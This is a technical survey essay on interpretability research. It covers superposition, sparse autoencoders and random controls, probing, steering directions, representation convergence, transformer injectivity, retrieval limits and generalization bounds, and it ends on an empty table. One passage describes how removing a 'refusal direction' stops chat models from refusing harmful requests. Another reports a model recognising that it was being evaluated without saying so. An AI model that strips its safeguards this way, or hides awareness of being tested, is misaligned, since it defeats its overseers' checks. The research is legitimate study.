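Most researchers who look for features inside a language model have assumed that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. This intuition comes partly from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". The vectors seemed to have one direction for gender and another for royalty.

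*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea an exact form. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is the strength of feature i in the current input. A feature's strength may depend on the text in a complicated way, and only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear. The paper also gave a reason to expect this format. Layers mostly multiply and add, so a unit in the next layer can read a feature stored this way in a single step.

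Single units, or neurons, often don't correspond to single features. One well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space with thousands of dimensions has enough nearly perpendicular directions for this, but that doesn't prove that trained networks use them.

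### A network small enough to solve

Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to find out when superposition occurs. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the sum of a_i(x_i − x_i′)² over the features, where a_i is the importance of feature i. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists three assumptions behind the design: concepts occur rarely, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance.

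How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

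We can work out a smaller case by hand, with two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, and a single number to store them in. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, and an active feature is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1. The network could store the first feature exactly and always output the average for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store the difference h = x₁ − x₂, and read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact unless both features are active at once, so the expected squared error is p²/3. Sharing the number this way is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing only the first feature. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 16%.

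The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the network would read the second feature as −x₁ every time the first was active alone.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, where the network stores only some of the features and those overlap, from full representation, where it stores all of them.

The toy network proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The experimenter chooses the features in the toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, or even an agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably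 devote a neuron to. They preferred the last but admitted it was slightly circular.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find the feature directions. They first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x that one layer produces at each token. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and then rebuilds x from the list:

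z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most of the latents to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, so x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active latents (plus a constant vector). Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Some designs replace the second term with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. To interpret a latent, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a person or another language model to describe what the passages have in common. Early autoencoders trained on small transformers had latents for DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers later applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

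The penalty on latents is needed because reconstruction alone can't single out the right directions. Suppose a layer represents cats and cars along two perpendicular directions. The directions "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", scaled to length 1, would reconstruct every vector equally well. For a text that mentions only a cat, the original pair needs one latent at 1, while the other pair needs two at 0.71, totalling 1.41, so the penalty favours the original pair. But if cats and cars always appeared together at equal strength, the penalty would be 1.41 for a single "cat plus car" latent and 2 for two separate latents, so the autoencoder would merge them. The directions it finds therefore depend on which things occur together in the text as well as on the model.

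In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability research didn't realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers on autoencoders reported the loss on a linear scale, where the increase looks small.

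### Random controls

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, all with the correct sparsity and number of latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. In one, only 3 of the 3,200 directions matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

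Some real features occur much more often than others. When Korznikov and colleagues built this variation into artificial data, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all for the most common features, although each design accounted for 71% of the variance. The artificial data were probably more crowded than a real layer. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add noise of about 0.44 to the reading of a feature with strength 1. With 160 active in 2,304 dimensions, as in one of their autoencoders for a real model, the noise would be about 0.26. Even so, an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well when most of its directions are wrong.

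Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones, using activations from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One restricted version fixed the latents' directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. A third let the directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as the ordinary ones.

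| Measure | Ordinary | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few latents identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing latents edits one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with slightly movable directions is only a partly random control, so its latents could have learned a good deal. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in whichever perpendicular direction training pushes it, whereas a random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.02 in any given direction. But the scores still can't show that ordinary training has found the right directions, since very different directions score about as well.

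Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models unable to predict text. They trained autoencoders on the models' activations, had a language model describe a sample of the latents, and tested whether it could use the descriptions to tell which tokens activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

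The sparsity of words in text may explain this result. Any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network may pass that sparse pattern along, so the autoencoder finds latents that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. An average description score doesn't capture this difference, because a description as simple as "responds to the word *the*" can still be accurate.

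*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for their number.

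### Comparison with a linear probe

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on probing, which means predicting from a model's activations whether a text has some property. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the raw activations, fitted to labelled examples. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page, and used five standard probing methods as baselines. They added probes that used only the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes.

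For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data, as a practitioner would. The separate test data matters because reporting the best test score from many autoencoders can make the method look better than it is. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

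Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the latents to help more when data were poor. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and wrong labels for up to half of the examples. They also tested probes on text that differed from the training data, such as text in another language. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Some latents revealed mislabelled data, but simple baselines could do that too. These results concern properties that people have already thought to label. An autoencoder may still help researchers find properties that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do.

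### Adding and removing a direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and observe what happens to the output. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a chat model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from an activation vector h by computing

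h′ = h − (h·r)r

Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence is strong because the experimenters could both cause and prevent refusal, and did so in many models. It doesn't show that the direction represents only refusal, or that no other direction would have a similar effect.

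A successful intervention can also be misleading, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues found. Suppose activity along a direction u depends on whether a text is in French, but no later layer uses it. Suppose also that changing the activity along another direction, v, would affect the language of the output, but this activity never varies on ordinary text. An experimenter takes the activity along u + v from a French text and inserts it into an English one. Because the two texts differ along u, this also changes the activity along v, and the model switches to French. The experimenter would conclude that the model uses u + v to represent French, although it normally uses neither u nor v for this.

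Many directions have little effect on a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer that behaviour.

Some features need more than one direction to represent them. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, counting two days forward is a rotation of about 103 degrees. A single direction cannot represent this circle because, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate along the direction of Monday. When the experimenters moved the activations around the circle in two models, the answers to questions such as "what is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly. This is consistent with a broader version of the linear hypothesis, in which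 a feature can occupy a plane or another space of a few dimensions, but an autoencoder with one direction per latent would split the circle into several pieces.

### Different explanations of one network

Even a perfect record of a model's behaviour can fit more than one set of internal directions. Elhage and colleagues show this for word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that act on the embeddings by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The new model gives the same outputs, but its embeddings have completely different coordinates, so the individual coordinates can't have a meaning of their own. The argument fails for neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so mixing them would change the outputs.

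Autoencoders make this problem worse because their results depend on random starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. A latent that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but it can't be part of the one correct list of the model's features.

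More detailed explanations can conflict too. Two teams studied small networks trained to combine permutations, which means taking two ways of reordering a set of objects and working out the effect of doing one after the other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that each team published what looked like a valid account of how the same model did this, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent. Each account fitted its team's evidence, so fitting the evidence could not have been enough to establish either.

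### Whether different models represent the world alike

Researchers could worry less about such ambiguity if different models arrived at the same representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Their evidence was that similarity scores between models rose with capability.

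In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. In each pair, the vision model processed 1,024 images and the language model processed their captions. One standard score, CKA, compares the two models' whole patterns of similarity among the 1,024 items. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each item's ten closest items in each model and counts how many appear in both lists.

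Both scores can be above zero for unrelated models. Suppose two models produce independent random vectors of widths d₁ and d₂ for n items, with each entry having mean 0 and variance 1. The covariances between their entries should average zero, but chance makes their squares add up to about d₁d₂/(n − 1). CKA therefore has a baseline that grows with width, and the widest vectors in this comparison had eight times as many entries as there were items. The expected neighbour overlap for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), which is about 1% here at any width.

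Depth causes a second problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 chances to get a high score by luck. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so the scores would tend to rise with capability even if the representations did not converge.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from many such shuffles. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

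The representations of more capable models apparently match more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the neighbour score does not constrain distances, so a high score is not evidence of a common geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between relations and distances, and applies it to whole representations as well as to small neighbourhoods. Shared neighbours would not be enough for a steering vector found in one model to work in another.

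### A procedure for checking a claim

These cases suggest how to test a claim about what a model represents, such as the claim that a certain direction in layer 20 of a chat model represents that a text is in French.

1. State the claim so that it could fail. It might say that activity along the direction separates French texts from others with an AUROC above 0.95, and that removing the direction makes the model continue at least half of all French texts in another language. An AUROC of 0.8 would then refute it.

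2. Fix the prediction before looking at the results. The researcher writes down the layer, the token position, the test texts and the thresholds. Someone who chooses the best of 40 layers afterwards has made 40 tests and has to correct for them.

3. Intervene as well as correlate. The researcher removes the direction from French texts, adds it to English ones, and checks that the model can still do arithmetic in both cases. A model that stops writing French because it has stopped writing anything sensible does not support the claim.

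4. Compare with random controls. These should include other directions, the same architecture with random weights, and a simple probe. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space are a weak control, since most of them hardly overlap with the directions in which activations vary. Korznikov and colleagues also drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which gives a more demanding comparison.

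5. Use new inputs and new training seeds. The test texts might include French poems, text messages, and Spanish texts with many of the same names. The researcher should also refit the probe or autoencoder from other random starts. A claim about language models in general needs other language models too.

6. Correct for the number of hypotheses. If a researcher tests 10,000 directions at p = 0.01, about 100 will pass even if none of them represents anything.

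The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.01 and 10,000 directions, each direction would need a p-value of at most one in a million. The smallest p-value a shuffling test can give is 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles, so 200 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.005, and reaching one in a million takes 999,999. Splitting the data needs far fewer shuffles. The researcher can search all 10,000 directions on one half, choose the best five, and test only those on the other half. The threshold is then 0.002, which takes 499 shuffles to reach.

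### Accurate and appealing explanations

A claim that passes these tests may still be a poor explanation, and two rival claims may both pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework for choosing between explanations. To count as mechanistic, an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. They then list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several philosophical accounts of science and write most of them as formulas.

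Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its author already had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data collected later. Being easy to read or satisfying is not one of the criteria. An appealing explanation can do well on accuracy because its author can adjust it to fit existing data, but the author can't adjust it to fit data that don't exist yet. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe from eight latents to detect the phrase "living room". One latent was described as "mentions of living rooms", and another as relating to objects and materials for scientific experiments. The second had helped to fit the training data, presumably by accident. When they kept only the latent that a language model ranked as most relevant, the AUROC on translated text rose by 0.024.

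Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask whether an explanation is hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They define it with the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its length, both in bits. Suppose an explanation gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 independent observations. The logarithm of its accuracy is 100 × log₂(0.9), or about −15 bits. Its author could add an exception to cover the failures, but this would improve accuracy by at most 15 bits, so an exception that takes 20 bits to write down isn't justified. With 1,000 observations, the exception could improve accuracy by up to 152 bits and might be justified.

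By this standard, a sparse autoencoder's account of a model is often too easy to vary. Some latents are active but hardly affect the model's output, so they are almost free parameters, and researchers can add more latents without a clear reason. The account's simplicity also depends on the measure, since an autoencoder may use only 50 latents for each input but draw them from a list of perhaps a million. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore proposed judging autoencoders by the length of the complete description.

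Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations, which trace a behaviour through particular components, as better at identifying causes. But circuit researchers usually study one behaviour at a time and rarely connect their findings or derive general laws. The method Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising uses an explanation to prove a guarantee about the model's accuracy, so a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee. The ratings are their own judgements, and their framework has no rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler or more general explanation.

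### The dispute over full explanation

For several years, many researchers hoped to explain entire models. Amodei described the goal as a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Two leading teams have since turned to narrower goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems. They advise researchers to choose a measurable task, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and develop new ones only when those fail.

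Anthropic's team followed a year later, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the need for practical tools has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Models have also been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks, and investigators need to find out what led to them.

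One of the newer tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods supported this finding. The training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. In sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction did not guarantee correct features. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers are also still developing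 sparse autoencoders. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

Others think full explanation has become more realistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the field to superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read this supposed combination. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that model, InceptionV1, had been interpretable, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained it with a modernized architecture of the same size and on the same data.

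Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed through small, reasonable steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an Anthropic team rated the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata acknowledges that the audit's percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

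Two other studies report similar results, although Cammarata is also an author of the first. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they will be active. They also compare neurons with random directions, a control that much earlier work lacked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which would seem unrelated if one looked only at what activates the neuron. By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

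These results are evidence against the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but they don't rule out superposition in the original sense, which only requires more features than dimensions. Each neuron adds its output to a shared vector that passes from layer to layer. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons and a shared vector with 12,288 entries, so the neurons' output directions must overlap even if every neuron has a single clear function. The dispute is over whether researchers need to untangle the network with a second model before they can study it.

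Readable neurons may not be enough for a full explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites evidence from Tigges and colleagues that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises the loss by only 2.9%. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, however, cutting the computing power used in training to about a sixth would raise the loss by the same amount. The discarded activations may therefore contain a good deal of what the model has learned.

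According to the same post, nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the findings hold for models with unpublished architectures, though at least some probably do. The post also says that researchers originally wanted to explain models so that they could anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. For that purpose, a description of a neuron has to hold on unusual prompts as well as on the ordinary text used to write it.

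## Theorems that cover whole classes of models

A theorem applies to all inputs and networks that meet its assumptions, so it can rule out failures on unusual prompts that tests on sample texts might miss. Researchers still have to find out whether the models people use come close enough to those assumptions.

### Whether two prompts can become identical inside a model

Several parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's average from each entry and divides by the spread, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Attention averages vectors, and different sets of vectors can have the same average. Many researchers therefore expected that two different prompts could produce exactly the same vector, which would make them indistinguishable to the model.

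In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability is zero that a transformer computes the same vector at the last token of two different prompts. The transformer predicts the next token from this vector. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, that the starting parameters come from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with a learning rate between 0 and 1.

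The mistaken intuition came from thinking about all possible vectors. Normalisation merges (1, 3) with (2, 6), but there are only finitely many prompts, and two of them would produce vectors that merge only by coincidence. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise says that transformers are invertible if the inputs are restricted to real sequences of tokens, though not in the strict mathematical sense.

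To make "coincidence" exact, the proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the smooth activation functions in most current language models. The ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. Adding, multiplying or composing real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so a transformer built from them is a real-analytic function of its parameters.

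For two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the parameters are θ. The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being one.

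It is therefore enough to find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, switching off the layers leaves a final vector equal to that token's embedding plus a marker for its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first place where they differ. Random starting parameters therefore separate the pair with probability one. This extends to all prompts at once because there are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume.

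Training could still move the parameters to values that cause a collision. For the loss ½ax², a gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so if ηa is exactly 1, the step sends every starting value to zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had to rule this out for transformers. Their argument uses the factor by which a training step scales small volumes, which is also a real-analytic function of the parameters and is nonzero somewhere. A step therefore can't send a set of parameters that has volume to a set that has none.

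To check the theorem against real models, the researchers ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs of final vectors. They counted a distance below 10^−6 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors in the last layer were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. This is still a tiny sample, since prompts of 20 tokens alone form more than 10^187 pairs.

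The experiments matter because real computers don't meet the theorem's assumptions. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a computer can store only finitely many settings of a model's parameters, and every finite set has measure zero. Taken literally, the theorem therefore allows every model on a real computer to have collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding activations to 4 bits caused a modest number of collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but reports none at 8 bits or full precision. The theorem is also about training by gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam.

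Nikolaou and colleagues also showed how to recover a prompt from a model's activations. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Someone who has one layer's vectors for every position can therefore work from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the next vector. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. By trying likely tokens first, the researchers recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. A company that stores such activations is in effect storing its users' text. The last vector alone determines the prompt, but the researchers have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector.

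They conclude that when a probe fails to find some property of the prompt, the information is still present, though the model may not use it. The theorem holds for random parameters as well as trained ones, so it can't explain anything a model has learned. It also sets no minimum distance between the vectors for two different prompts, so a model could treat the prompts almost identically.

### Which sets of documents a search system can return

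Many search systems turn each document and each query into a vector. They score a document by its inner product with the query, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and return the k documents with the highest scores. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so one might expect that such a system could return any set of documents.

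In two dimensions, there are some sets of documents that no query can return. If four documents lie around a circle, the two closest to any query are always neighbours. There are six possible pairs, and no query can return either of the two pairs made up of opposite documents.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for any number of dimensions d. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that every set of k documents, out of n, has a query that returns it. Suppose also that each query scores every relevant document at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. The margin γ protects the results from noise and rounding. Then

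C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents.

The proof shows that the queries must be far apart. Let u and u′ be the queries for two different sets, and choose a document v that belongs only to the first set and a document v′ that belongs only to the second. Query u scores v at least 2γ above v′, and u′ scores v′ at least 2γ above v. Adding these inequalities shows that the inner product of u − u′ with v − v′ is at least 4γ. Since v − v′ has length at most 2, u − u′ has length at least 2γ. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so there are at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries.

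For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten, and 425 for sets of 100. These are well below the dimension of the largest embeddings in research, which is about 4,096.

The figure for sets of 100 is also misleading, because no number of dimensions gives a margin of 0.1. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the best possible margin for all sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. Giving every document its own axis achieves this margin, since a query that points equally along k of the axes scores 1/√k with those documents and 0 with the rest. For k = 100, the best margin is about 0.05.

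If a tiny margin is acceptable, five dimensions are enough for pairs, however many documents there are. Document number i gets the vector (1, i, i², i³, i⁴), and the query for documents a and b consists of the coefficients of the polynomial ½ − (x − a)²(x − b)². The score of document i is the polynomial's value at x = i, which is ½ for a and b and at most −½ for every other document. In 1985, Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl proved that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k. But scaling the vectors to length 1 nearly eliminates the margin. For pairs among a million documents, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10^−26, which ordinary computer arithmetic would lose.

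Their main theorem, on large margins, shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log n is enough to get close to the best margin, so the dimension needs to grow only slowly as the collection grows. They start from an ideal arrangement in many dimensions and shrink the document vectors with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. They don't have to shrink the queries, because a query with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the document vectors, with the irrelevant ones reversed, has length at least m. There are infinitely many such averages, but each lies close to a plain average of a limited number of vectors, so it is enough to preserve the lengths of a finite list of plain averages.

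The theorem describes only a rate of growth, so engineers can't use it to choose the number of dimensions. With the proof's constants, keeping half of the best margin for pairs among a million documents would take roughly ten million dimensions or more, although a million are enough if each document has its own axis.

The two teams also got different results from similar experiments. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the document and query vectors directly, without any text, and added documents until it could no longer get every pair right. By extending the resulting curve, they estimated limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, and took these to be the best that any embedding model could do. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training loss, and the optimiser needed close to five dimensions almost regardless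 of the number of documents. The original curve evidently reflected a limit of the training loss more than one of the space.

Real embedding models do much worse than either limit. For a test called LIMIT, Weller and colleagues created 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. Leading models struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. In a smaller version with 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. For 46 documents and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires three dimensions, and directly optimised vectors solved the task with 12, while the models had between 1,024 and 4,096.

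The theorem therefore can't explain why the models failed, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures suggest other weaknesses. Training a model on similar questions barely helped. The questions were easy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 correctly when it could read them together with the 46 documents. Larger vectors improved the embedding models' scores, so dimension matters in practice for reasons that the theorem doesn't capture. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) fits an empirical joint law for vector size and model size.

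### Guarantees about new text

Theorists have had more success relating how badly a network overfits to the number of bits needed to write down the trained model than to its number of parameters, which turned out to be a poor guide.

Suppose a model's error on each document lies between 0 and 1, and someone fixes the model before drawing m documents at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true average error exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). This doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training chooses the model to fit its documents. The guarantee has to hold for every model that training could have produced. One therefore gives each possible model h a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability δ before seeing the data, with shares that add up to at most 1. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives

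true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

for all models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A model that compresses to C bits can have a share of about 2^(−C), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69C.

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. With 8 million training documents, the square root is about 9.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. Bringing the square root down to 0.1 would require compressing the model to about 29 kilobytes.

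Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got the first useful guarantees by training models that were easy to compress. They started from random parameters, which anyone can reproduce from a short seed, and let training change them only through a much shorter list of numbers. They then rounded those numbers and counted the bits needed to store them. The usual loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability near zero, so they capped it by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions. The resulting model was much worse than an ordinary GPT-2. It needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

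*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses tokens instead of documents as the data points. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the paper replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a version for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. Because there are far more tokens than documents, the method can handle much larger models and only requires rounding the weights after ordinary training.

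| Model | Data points | Next-token error, at most | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
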